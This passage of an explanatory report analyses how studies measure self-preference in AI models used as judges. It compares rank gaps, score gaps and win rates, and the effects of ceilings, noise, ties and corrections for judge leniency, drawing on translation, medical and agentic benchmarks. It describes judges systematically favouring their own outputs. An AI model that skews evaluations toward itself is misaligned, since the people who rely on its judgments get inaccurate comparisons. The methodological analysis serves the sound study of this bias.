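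In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the advantage also varied between tests. They had at least six models write tests in subjects including medicine and computer science, and at least ten models take them. Automatic checks scored about 78% of the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the rest. The researchers calculated the advantage as each model's average score on tests by its own developer's models minus its average on other developers' tests. However, a difference in raw scores also grows when a developer's models write easy tests. Using ranks avoids most of this problem, as does dividing by the average score of reference models.

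### Repetitive texts

The translation study attributes part of the bias to texts that are repetitive and typical of the model that wrote them. Random topics and styles did not prevent this.

One sign was limited vocabulary, measured by the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. In Aymara and Bemba, all three models' texts had less varied vocabulary than human-written ones. The average ratios for Gemini and Claude also differed from each other by almost 1.5 standard deviations.

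Some texts broke down into repetition. The researchers flagged any text that repeated a four-word sequence ten or more times, and this caught 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini wrote the word *lurawinak* dozens of times in a row. When it translated the text into English, it left out the repetition and ended with a normal phrase about "various other activities".

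The researchers suggest that a model is better than its rivals at recognising and repairing its own faulty texts, but the evidence is thin. Gemini left the repetition in 47 of the 52 translations of its faulty Aymara texts, while GPT and Claude each left it in 49. For Gemini's 37 faulty Bemba texts, the figures were 30 for Gemini, 32 for GPT and 35 for Claude (my calculation from the published percentages).

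The breakdowns don't match the size of the bias well either. Gemini wrote more faulty texts in Aymara than in Bemba, but its gap was much smaller in Aymara. Claude wrote no faulty texts but had the largest gap when it both wrote and graded. Claude's writing-only gap was the smallest of the three, which fits the explanation, but GPT's was larger than Gemini's.

To measure less obvious repetition, the researchers used chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Translation researchers normally use it to compare a translation with a reference. The team instead compared each model's texts with one another, so a high score meant the model often reused the same wording.

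They then took three groups of 50 from each model's 200 texts: the most repetitive by this measure, the most varied, and a random selection. These are the gaps when the models both wrote and graded, averaged over translation from Aymara and Bemba into English:

| Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most repetitive | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.685 |
| Random | 0.342 | 0.256 | 0.616 |
| Most varied | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.600 |

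The gap between self-rankings and peer rankings was smaller on the most varied texts than on the most repetitive ones, by 38% for Gemini, 12% for Claude and 5% for GPT (percentages calculated for this report). The difference was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT, whose gap was smallest on the random texts. Even on its most varied texts, Claude ranked itself 0.6 places better than its peers ranked it, so repetition explains little of its bias.

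The experiment also selected existing texts instead of rewriting them to be more varied. The repetitive texts may therefore have differed in other ways, such as length or difficulty, that could have caused some of the change in the gap.

### Translation out of English

The bias was much weaker when the models wrote English texts and translated them into other languages. These are the gaps with both roles:

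| Direction | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba to English | 0.591 | 0.202 | 0.617 |
| English to Bemba | 0.145 | −0.103 | −0.138 |
| Aymara to English | 0.157 | 0.315 | 0.617 |
| English to Aymara | −0.016 | 0.092 | −0.069 |

Out of English, no gap is as large as 0.15 in either direction, and four of the six are negative.

The researchers attribute this to how well the models know the language they write in. The models' texts are more alike in English than in other languages. The average type-token ratios of Gemini and GPT were 0.19 standard deviations apart in English and 0.78 in the other languages. By the chrF measure, Claude's English texts for the Bemba test were about as similar to Gemini's (36.75) and GPT's (36.47) as to each other (36.85). With such similar texts, a model should have little advantage on a test it wrote itself, and the writing-only gaps out of English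 were small, at −0.024 for Gemini, −0.054 for GPT and 0.076 for Claude.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the grading-only gaps shrank too, even though people wrote the source texts in that condition. Gemini's gap fell from 0.302 for translation into English to 0.110 for translation out of English, GPT's from 0.443 to −0.049, and Claude's from 0.303 to −0.099. The researchers suggest that judges respond more strongly to patterns in their own writing when the translation is in English. That would explain the grading-only results without any difference in the source texts, but these gaps alone aren't enough to confirm it.

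### Chatbot questions, Chinese and weaker models

The researchers also tested the models on open-ended questions like those people ask on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The models wrote questions in English, Korean, Bemba and Aymara, and again the benchmarks favoured the models that created them. One English question was a rhymed riddle about finance in the City of London. The model that wrote such a riddle may understand it better than its rivals do, so some of its advantage could be real here too.

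In translation from Chinese to English, there was almost no bias to measure because all three models scored so high. On Gemini's test, Gemini averaged 6.000 and the other two averaged 5.998. On GPT's test, the three averages were within 0.007 points of each other. Scores on Claude's test were lower, which left slightly more room for differences, but the three averages were within 0.1 points of each other. Each model still gave itself the highest average, though GPT put itself only 0.001 points ahead of Claude.

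When nearly every translation gets the top mark, even a strongly biased judge can't score its own work much higher than the rest. Its gap would be near zero, so these results don't show that the models judge Chinese translations more fairly. This is partly why the researchers concentrated on languages with less training data.

The study gives more support to using these benchmarks to rank weaker models. In the Bemba test, all three judges put Gemma3-27B first, Mistral-large-2411 second and Qwen3-32B third. The judges' average ranks differed by at most 0.05 places for Gemma and for Mistral, and by up to 0.27 for Qwen3. Gemini showed no sign of favouring Gemma, another Google model. It gave Gemma an average rank of 1.125, between GPT's 1.110 and Claude's 1.160.

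The researchers conclude that such benchmarks can still help developers of open models, because the judges are much less biased when their own translations aren't in the comparison. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and these three models were easy to tell apart, with average ranks of about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. If the models were more evenly matched, a disagreement as large as the one over Qwen3 could change their order.

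## Comparing ranks or comparing scores

The translation study converted all its scores into ranks. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues had the same judges both score and rank the same answers. A judge can look biased on one scale and not on the other. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than its peers did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

### Three measures

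The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the gap between self-rankings and peer rankings. Answer Score Bias is the same gap measured in scores, where an answer's score is the average of a judge's marks on the five criteria.

Own-Answer Win Rate uses only the judge's own ranking. A ranking of eight answers contains seven comparisons between the judge's own answer and a rival's, and the win rate is the share of these that its own answer wins. Because the rankings have no ties, the win rate is simply the average self-rank on another scale. If $P_i$ is the win rate of judge $i$, then

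$$R_{ii} = 1 + (n-1)(1-P_i).$$

These are the results for the 620 clinical questions:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (points) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
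| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than their peers did, by an average of 1.22 places, or about 17% of the seven places an answer can move. The gap varied much more between judges than between medical specialties, where it ranged only from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. Specialty differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

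### What the win rate leaves out

A model's win rate rises when it writes better answers, whether or not it is biased. When planning the study's size, Ansari and colleagues assumed that a judge with no preference would have a 50% win rate, but this is correct only for a model whose answers are average.

Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers higher than its peers did, even though it gave them the win in only 18.8% of comparisons. By the formula above, that win rate corresponds to an average self-rank of 6.68. Adding its Answer Rank Bias of 0.32 gives an average peer rank of 7.00. A model ranked seventh of eight beats one of its seven rivals, a win rate of 14.3%, so Qwen gave itself 4.5 percentage points more wins than its peers' rankings imply (own arithmetic).

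The study's second task shows how the win rate changes with quality. The same eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, while another model, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four from each side. The judges ranked the full consultations and also versions cut off after two, four and six turns.

Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight. Its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41 places. Claude Opus 5's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4%, even though it scored its own consultations lower than its peers did at every length. The average rank gap across all eight judges was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half the gap for the clinical questions, and showed no clear trend as the consultations got longer.

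Chae and colleagues had a similar problem with raw scores. Seven of their ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections than to other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers attributed the differences to the quality of the selections and to two generous judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant self-preference.

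### Why scores and ranks give different results

The published averages imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.67 out of 5, while its peers gave them 4.42 (own arithmetic). A judge that scores itself this low can still rank itself near the top if it scores most other answers even lower. Terra's Answer Score Bias of −0.75 probably reflects a strict use of the scale, and separating that strictness from its treatment of its own answers would require a further correction.

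Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. *RankJudge* (2026) had judges separately score the two conversations in each pair, one good and one flawed. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation more than 4 points higher, while the three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher. Half a point is therefore a much larger difference for those three judges than for Gemini.

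Ranks avoid this problem, so Ansari and colleagues chose them for their main measure. But how much a score difference changes an answer's rank depends on how close the other answers' scores are. Five of the eight medical models had average scores within 0.25 points of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five, scored its own answers 0.32 points higher than its peers did. That difference is enough to move a model from the bottom of this group to the top, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rank gap was almost three places.

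Qwen 3.5 122B gave itself twice as large a bonus, 0.64 points, but its rank gap was only 0.73 places. The next model above it scored 0.58 points higher on average, so most of the bonus went on catching up. (These score differences also include each judge's general strictness or leniency.)

Some of the disagreement between scores and ranks comes from rounding. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) compared judges' scores with their direct choices between two answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the two conflicted for 23% of pairs. In some of these pairs, the judge chose the lower-scoring answer. In others, it chose one answer despite giving both the same score.

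The researchers argue that a five-point scale hides differences the judge can detect. They had the judge use a finer scale and averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of taking its most likely score. This reduced the conflicts to 15%.

### Without the rubric and with names shown

The judges might have favoured their own answers because those answers happened to suit the five criteria. To test this, Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions again, on overall quality alone. The average gap was 1.26 places, about the same as before. Only Qwen 3.8 27B's gap was no longer clearly above zero, at 0.16 places with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.35. This interval is wider than in the main test because this test used far fewer questions.

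In a second check on 200 questions, the researchers labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels raised judges' scores for work presented as their own. In the medical study, most of the gap was present without names, so hiding them does little to reduce it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to features such as style, formatting and ways of reasoning.

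Length doesn't explain the gap either. Doubling the length of an answer to a clinical question was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, but models favoured themselves less on answers that were longer than usual for them. In the consultations, they favoured themselves more on the longer ones.

### The ceiling on ranks

A model can't rank itself better than first, so its self-peer gap can't be larger than its peer average minus 1. Claude Opus 5's peers ranked its answers at about 2.01 on average, so its gap could be at most about 1.01 places. The table below gives the same calculation for all eight judges. The self-ranks come from the win rates, and adding the Answer Rank Bias to them gives the peer averages. These are this report's own calculations, and they leave out the correction for presentation order.

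| Judge | Self-rank | Peer average | Largest possible gap | Measured gap | Share of the room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.22 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 3.68 | 2.94 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 3.08 | 1.24 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 3.46 | 0.65 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 0.68 | 18% |
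| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 5.62 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 0.32 | 5% |

Ansari and colleagues note that Opus wrote the best answers but had only the fourth-largest gap. They take this as a sign that self-preference depends on the judge and not on the quality of its answers. But Opus could not have placed higher than fourth, because even if it had ranked itself first every time, its gap would have been 1.01, smaller than Gemini 3.7 Flash's 1.24. The order of the judges in this table and the earlier one therefore partly reflects how highly their answers rank.

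Dividing each gap by the available room doesn't solve the problem, because a model that writes the best answer to every question uses all of its room by ranking itself correctly. Opus's 96% could come from accurate judging or from a bias too strong for the scale to show in full.

Scores have a ceiling too, but Opus was further from it. Its peers gave its answers about 4.62 out of 5, so its score gap could have been as large as 0.38 (own arithmetic), but it was 0.02. This is some evidence against a strong bias, although Opus might also be strict with other models' answers and more lenient with its own.

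### How favouritism inflates other models' gaps

In a strict ranking, the average gap is $n/(n-1)$ times the average bias, because a judge that raises itself by $b$ places also pushes $b$ rivals down one place each. Some models can be pushed down more than others, so favouritism can inflate one model's gap much more than another's. In an invented example, the true order is A, B, C. Judge A ranks all three correctly, while B and C each put themselves first and keep the other two in the right order.

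| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Self-peer gap | True bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by model A | **1** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers by model B | 2 | **1** | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Answers by model C | 3 | 3 | **1** | 2 | 2 |

Model A makes no mistakes, yet it has a gap of one place because both rivals wrongly ranked themselves above it. The average gap is 1.5 places and the average bias is 1, which matches the formula.

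Claude Opus 5 may be in a similar position to model A. Terra's average self-rank was 1.44. Every placing below first adds at least one place, so Terra must have ranked itself first, and Opus second or worse, on at least 56% of the questions. By the same reasoning, Sol ranked itself first on at least 26%. Together, these rankings add at least 0.12 places to Opus's peer average (own arithmetic). If Opus's answers were the best on those questions, at least 0.12 of its 0.97-place gap comes from Terra and Sol favouring themselves.

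The two Qwen models are less exposed to this effect. When a judge moves its own answer from fifth to second, the answers in second, third and fourth place each drop one place, but those in seventh and eighth stay where they are.

### When noise becomes bias

Random error in ranks doesn't always average out, as it does over many readings of the bathroom scale. An answer that belongs in first place can only move down, so any random error in its rank makes its average rank worse.

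Suppose model A writes the best of three answers every time. Its peers make occasional mistakes and rank it first 60% of the time, second 30% and third 10%. Model A is a steadier judge and ranks itself first 90% of the time and second 10%. The two average ranks are

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1.$$

The self-peer gap is 0.4 places, even though no judge favours any model. Adding more questions would not remove the gap, because 1.5 and 1.1 are already the long-run averages.

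Statisticians know this effect from league tables. A unit's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of each rival's probability of ranking above it. If the data contain no information, each probability is one half, so the expected rank among $n$ units is the middle one, $(n+1)/2$. In *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, Laird and Louis (1989) showed that greater uncertainty pulls a school's expected rank towards the middle.

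*Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* (Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg, 2009) applied the method to the pregnancy rates of 13 Dutch fertility clinics. The best clinic had an expected rank of 1.4 instead of 1, and the worst had 11.9 instead of 13.

Scores near the end of a scale can have the same problem. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales* gives the example of a person whose true value is 85 out of 100 but whose answers vary by 15 points or more in either direction. Answers that would exceed 100 are recorded as 100, so the average falls below 85. A scale with fewer points makes this worse.

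At the bottom of a ranking, noise instead improves a model's average rank. If model C always writes the worst of three answers, a steady judge might give it an average rank of 2.9 and a noisy judge 2.5. If C is the noisy judge and its peers are steady, it also has a gap of 0.4 places. Models that write better answers plausibly also judge more reliably. In that case, noise alone would make both the best and the worst models appear to favour themselves.

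Noise can't explain the largest gaps in the medical study. Sol ranked itself 1.74 on average, while its peers ranked it 4.68. The peer ranking is close to the middle rank of 4.5, so random errors would barely change Sol's average.

Qwen 3.8 27B provides weaker evidence of self-preference. Its self-rank of 6.68 is only 13% of the way from its peers' 7.00 to the middle (own arithmetic), and a slightly noisier judge could produce that difference without any favouritism. Its rankings of the other models could help settle the question, because a noisy judge should also place Opus closer to the middle than other judges do, and self-preference alone wouldn't explain that.

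Ansari and colleagues ran each judging condition once, so their results don't show how much a judge's rankings change when it repeats the task. The check without the rubric gives a rough indication. Judges' rankings with and without the rubric agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time, on the best answer 87.1% of the time, and on the full order of all eight answers only 16.1% of the time. Some of these changes may come from the different instructions, but they show how easily answers of similar quality change places.

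### How ties bring leniency back

A judge that ranks answers directly can be told not to allow ties. Researchers who convert scores into ranks must decide how to handle equal scores, which are common even on fine scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different values and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it almost always chose one, even though the prompt allowed a tie.

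The judges in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* could give only six different scores. Tied translations share the better rank, so three translations with equal scores all get rank 1. The low column totals in the Bemba table show how often this happened. If two translations tied for first leave the other in third place, Gemini's total of 3.85 means it gave all three translations the same score for between 58% and 72% of its texts. The range is 18% to 46% for GPT and 30% to 53% for Claude (own arithmetic).

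Under this rule, a lenient judge gives everyone better ranks as well as better scores. Suppose two peers agree on the correct order of three models, while the remaining model, as judge, gives every answer the top score. It doesn't favour itself over anyone, but it can still have a self-peer gap:

| True place of the lenient judge's answers | Gap if tied answers share the better rank | Gap if they share the average rank |
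|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |

Giving tied answers the better rank can only make the lenient judge look self-preferring. Statisticians usually give tied units the average of the ranks they occupy, as Laird and Louis do. Three tied answers then each get rank 2, and the column still adds up to 6. The judge's apparent bias now depends on the quality of its answers, as it does with noise, but the errors cancel out over the three cases.

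*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalent rule for benchmark leaderboards. The study repeatedly sampled tasks from a coding benchmark and ranked its 173 models on each sample. When models tied, each got an equal share of every rank they occupied together. The two models tied for the lead on the full benchmark came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time. Ranking such closely matched models in a strict order would imply a difference that the scores barely support.

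In the Bemba table, Gemini gave the three models an average rank of 1.28, while GPT gave them 1.54 and Claude 1.47. Gemini's ranks were about 0.22 places better than its peers' on average (own arithmetic), which is more than a third of its self-peer gap of 0.61. Some of the difference could come from Gemini favouring itself, since the average includes its self-rank. Some could come from the texts, because each judge graded a different set of translations. But some may be leniency towards all three models, which the conversion to ranks was supposed to remove.

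## Separating self-preference from a judge's strictness

If a judge is lenient or strict with every model, including itself, its self-peer gap changes even when it treats its own answers like any other model's. Researchers can correct for this because the judge's leniency or strictness also affects the scores it gives other models. The resulting adjusted gap can differ from the simple gap in sign as well as size.

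### The additive model

The usual correction assumes that a score is a sum of separate parts. If $S_{ij}$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to model $i$'s answers, then

$$S_{ij} = \mu + q_i + \lambda_j \quad (i \neq j), \qquad S_{ii} = \mu + q_i + \lambda_i + p_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $q_i$ is how far the quality of model $i$'s answers lies above or below it. The leniency $\lambda_j$ is positive for a generous judge and negative for a strict one. The self term $p_i$, which appears only on the diagonal of the judge matrix, is the number of points a judge adds to its own score beyond its usual leniency. The equations leave out random errors because they mostly average out over many questions.

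Subtracting the peer average from the self-score gives

$$G_i = p_i + \left(\lambda_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\lambda_j\right).$$

The overall average and the quality of the answers cancel, so the simple gap is the self term plus the difference between the judge's leniency and its peers'. A judge with no self-preference has a gap of 1 if it scores everyone a point higher than its peers do. A judge that adds a point to its own score has a gap of 0 if it is also a point stricter than its peers.

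In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in a crisis, three judges scored 25 models, including themselves. Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient judge, and its simple gap was about 0.10, compared with −0.01 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (own arithmetic). Yet Maverick ranked itself last of the 25 models. After the researchers removed its leniency, the remainder was −0.009. The largest remainder for a judge scoring another model was 0.058, so they concluded that none of the three judges had material self-preference.

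### Comparing a judge's view of itself with its peers' view

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case, a judge whose strictness hid its self-preference. Nine models each carried out the same 178 requests, which users had sent to a commercial AI tool for scientists. Three judges then opened the files each model had produced and scored every result from 0 to 10, with the models' names removed. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models, while the third, Qwen3.8 Max, was not.

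The correction starts with how much higher a judge scores itself than it scores the other models. It then subtracts the same difference as the judge's peers see it:

$$A_i = \left(S_{ii} - \bar S_{\text{others},\,i}\right) - \left(\bar S_{i,\,\text{peers}} - \bar S_{\text{others},\,\text{peers}}\right).$$

In each average, the first subscript shows whose answers received the scores and the second shows who gave them. These are the published averages, with the differences and simple gaps worked out from them:

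| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for itself | 7.90 | 7.26 |
| Judge's average score for the other models | 5.06 | 6.11 |
| Difference | 2.84 | 1.15 |
| Peers' average score for the judge | 8.10 | 6.80 |
| Peers' average score for the other models | 6.09 | 5.76 |
| Difference | 2.01 | 1.04 |
| **Adjusted gap** | **0.83** | **0.11** |
| Simple gap | −0.20 | 0.46 |

Sol scored itself 2.84 points above the other models. Its strictness doesn't affect that difference, because it lowers the scores Sol gives itself and the others alike. Sol's work was good, and its peers also scored it above the others, by 2.01 points. Subtracting that from 2.84 leaves an adjusted gap of 0.83 points.

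The simple gaps are misleading for both judges. Sol scored the other models about 1.03 points lower than its peers did, but itself only 0.20 points lower. It was therefore more lenient with itself, even though its simple gap makes it seem to underrate itself slightly. Grok seems to overrate itself by almost half a point, mainly because Sol, a strict judge, was one of its two peers. Grok gave itself 7.26, while Sol gave it 6.15 and Qwen 7.46.

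Sol's adjusted gap is about twice its lead on the leaderboard, where it averaged 8.04 and second-place Claude Opus 5 averaged 7.61. Sol was the only judge to put itself first. Sol gave Opus 6.40, while Grok gave it 8.15 and Qwen gave it 8.29. Without Sol's scores, Opus would lead Sol about 8.2 to 8.1 (own arithmetic).

The additive model assumes that a judge is equally strict with all other models, but Sol wasn't. Its score was 0.37 points below the peer average for Gemma 4 31B and 1.82 points below for Opus. Some of this variation arises because a judge can't mark a poor answer down very far before reaching the bottom of the scale. Brueckner and colleagues point out that this makes Sol look less strict than it is and so shrinks the estimate of its self-preference. Sol was 1.53 points stricter than its peers on the four models from other companies that those peers scored above 6. Using only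 those four to estimate Sol's strictness would give an adjusted gap of 1.32 (own arithmetic).

### Subtracting the row and column averages

*Composition, Not Conversation* uses another correction for its matrix of eleven models that answer questions about images. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer, and each cell of the matrix is the share of one model's answers that one judge accepted as correct. From each cell, the researchers subtracted the model's average over all judges and the judge's average over all models. Both of these averages contain the overall average, so they added it back once:

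$$r_{ij} = S_{ij} - \bar S_{i\cdot} - \bar S_{\cdot j} + \bar S.$$

The result is a residual, the part of a score that the model's quality and the judge's leniency don't explain.

Changing the judge could alter these scores about as much as changing the model being judged. The most lenient judge accepted 72.0% of all answers and the strictest 40.4%, a difference of about 32 percentage points. The models' average scores ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%, a difference of about 30 points.

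All eleven diagonal residuals were positive, with an average of 2.6 percentage points. They ranged from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average would be about 1.6 (my calculation). The consistent direction is stronger evidence of self-preference than the average. If each residual were equally likely to be positive or negative, all eleven would be positive only about 1 time in 2,000.

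Qwen2.5-VL-3B was also the weakest model, which makes its 12.9 points hard to interpret. The additive model assumes that all judges distinguish equally sharply between good and bad answers. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would accept about the same share of everyone's answers. It would overrate every weak model, including itself if it were weak, and this would look like self-preference. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average was about 15 points below the middle of the models' range (own arithmetic), so poor judgement alone could produce a residual of roughly the observed size. Its scores for the other weak models could help distinguish poor judgement from self-preference.

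Two of the ten judges in the study by Chae and colleagues hardly distinguished between answers. Near-zero gaps from such judges are weak evidence about self-preference, but they count as evidence against it in a model with one self term for all judges. The researchers therefore also fitted a model in which each judge had its own self term. The averages stayed the same, but the standard deviation of the self terms across judges was 0.41 to 0.63, which was large compared with the averages. Some judges may thus favour themselves even though the group as a whole showed no significant self-preference.

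### Two formulas for the same correction

On a full square matrix, the diagonal residual and the adjusted gap in *K-Bench* differ only by a constant factor. To see this, let $D$ be a model's self-score, $R$ the total of its row, $C$ the total of its column and $T$ the total of the whole matrix. Then

$$A_i = D - \frac{C-D}{n-1} - \frac{R-D}{n-1} + \frac{T-R-C+D}{(n-1)^2}.$$

Putting everything over $(n-1)^2$ and collecting terms gives

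$$A_i = \frac{n^2D - nR - nC + T}{(n-1)^2} = \left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2\left(D - \frac{R}{n} - \frac{C}{n} + \frac{T}{n^2}\right) = \left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2 r_{ii}.$$

The residual is smaller because the row and column averages include the self-score, so subtracting them removes some of the self-preference along with the quality and the leniency. The formula in *K-Bench* compares the self-score with averages that exclude it.

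The factor is 1.21 for eleven models and 2.25 for three. By the *K-Bench* formula, the average in the eleven-model study would be 3.1 points instead of 2.6, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's figure would be 15.6 instead of 12.9 (own arithmetic). The choice of formula never changes the order of the models within one square matrix, but it does affect comparisons between studies. The *K-Bench* matrix isn't square, since three judges scored nine models, so the factor there is 9/8 × 3/2, or about 1.69. By the eleven-model study's formula, Sol's residual would be 0.49 points.

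### Recalculating the Bemba table

Xu and colleagues' table of ranks for Bemba-to-English translation shows how much the correction can matter with only three models. The calculation is easier if we rearrange the *K-Bench* formula so that the adjusted gap is the simple gap minus the judge's extra leniency towards the other models. For ranks, extra leniency means giving those models a lower average rank number than the judge's peers do.

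Gemini gave the other two models an average rank of 1.425, and its peers gave them 1.455. Gemini was therefore more lenient by 0.03 places, and subtracting this lowers its gap from 0.61 to 0.58. The table below gives the results for all three models. Its last two columns leave out the ranks that the peers gave themselves. All figures are this report's own calculations, rounded at the end.

| Model | Simple gap | Extra leniency | Adjusted gap | Extra leniency, without peers' self-ranks | Adjusted gap, without peers' self-ranks |
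|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Claude | 0.62 | −0.39 | 1.01 | −0.26 | 0.87 |

The first correction raises GPT's gap from 0.20 to 0.54. GPT gave the other two models an average rank of 1.725, while its peers gave them 1.378, which makes GPT look strict. The peer average includes the ranks Gemini (1.00) and Claude (1.17) gave themselves, and these favourable self-ranks make GPT's peers look more lenient towards others than they are.

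Without the self-rankings, two ranks remain to compare with GPT's 1.725. Claude ranked Gemini at 1.70 and Gemini ranked Claude at 1.64, an average of 1.67. GPT was therefore only slightly strict, and its gap is 0.25.

Gemini's gap changes in the other direction. GPT ranked Claude at 1.93 and Claude ranked GPT at 1.54, an average of 1.735, while Gemini gave the same two models an average of 1.425. Gemini ranked its rivals 0.31 places better than they ranked each other, and this leniency accounts for half of its simple gap. The first correction missed this because the self-ranks of GPT and Claude made those two judges look almost as lenient as Gemini. Claude was stricter than its peers in both calculations, so both corrections raise its gap.

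In the additive model, including the peers' self-ranks inflates each adjusted gap by the peers' average self term divided by $n-1$. This is half of the average self term with three models and a tenth with eleven. Leaving out the peers' self-scores in the eleven-model study would lower the average from 3.1 points to 2.9. In *K-Bench*, Sol's score for itself is one of the 16 averages used to calculate how the peers score Grok's rivals, and it accounts for about 0.05 of Grok's adjusted gap of 0.11 (own arithmetic).

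Even the last column of the Bemba table may overstate self-preference, because ranks don't fit the additive model well. When a judge puts its own translation ahead of two others that deserved to tie with it, the other two move down. The correction treats their worse ranks as strictness and adds to the judge's gap, so it counts the same favouritism twice. Claude's 0.87 could be too high for this reason.

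In a ranking without ties, all judges give the same average rank, so there is no leniency to remove, and the *K-Bench* formula just multiplies the simple gap by $n/(n-1)$. In the medical study, which had eight models, this would raise the average gap from 1.22 places to 1.39, although the models actually overplaced themselves by only 1.07 places on average. The average diagonal residual would match that true figure.

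The correction also does not remove any real advantage a model has on the texts it wrote. It removes a difference in difficulty between the judges' texts only if that difference affects all three models equally.

### Self-enhancement in people

Psychologists had the same problem with self-enhancement, people's tendency to see themselves too favourably. In a 1994 study that Taylor and colleagues (2003) describe, John and Robins asked people to rate their own performance in a managerial group discussion. They compared these ratings with those from the other group members and from staff, which is a self-peer gap with people as the judges. People who rated themselves more highly than others rated them also scored higher on measures of narcissism.

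Other psychologists instead compared how people rated themselves with how they rated everyone else. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) traced this measure to Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison, and traced the comparison of self-ratings with peers' ratings of the same person to Gordon Allport's work on self-insight. They argued that researchers had prolonged a debate about whether self-enhancement is good for people by not recognising that the two measures differ.

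The additive model shows how each comparison can find self-enhancement where there is none. Festinger's does so when a capable person accurately rates herself above her colleagues, and Allport's does so when a person thinks well of everybody, himself included.

To avoid both errors, Kwan and colleagues used co-author David Kenny's social relations model, which applies to groups whose members all rate one another. The perceiver effect is how favourably a person rates others in general, and the target effect is how favourably others rate that person. Removing both from a self-rating leaves what the researchers call unique self-perception, which corresponds to the self term $p_i$. The model estimates the two effects only from people's ratings of one another. For the Bemba ranks, this gives the same results as leaving out the peers' self-ranks.

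*Narcissism in Action* (2025), a study of teams in escape rooms, found a perceiver effect on nearly every trait, meaning that participants differed consistently in how they rated their teammates. It found no significant target effect for competence, so there was little sign that teammates agreed on who was competent. Participants who rated themselves as competent also tended to rate others as competent, so a simple self-peer gap would partly measure this general generosity.

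Removing the target effect can also change a study's conclusions. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* (Kwan, John and colleagues, 2008) compared the methods in four studies. Under Festinger's approach, people who self-enhanced seemed better adjusted psychologically. The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for the target effect, which suggests that it came from how well others regarded these people rather than from an inflated self-view. The researchers also found that with rankings, the comparison with peers became equivalent to their own measure, as it does for AI judges that rank without ties.

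### Errors that all the judges share

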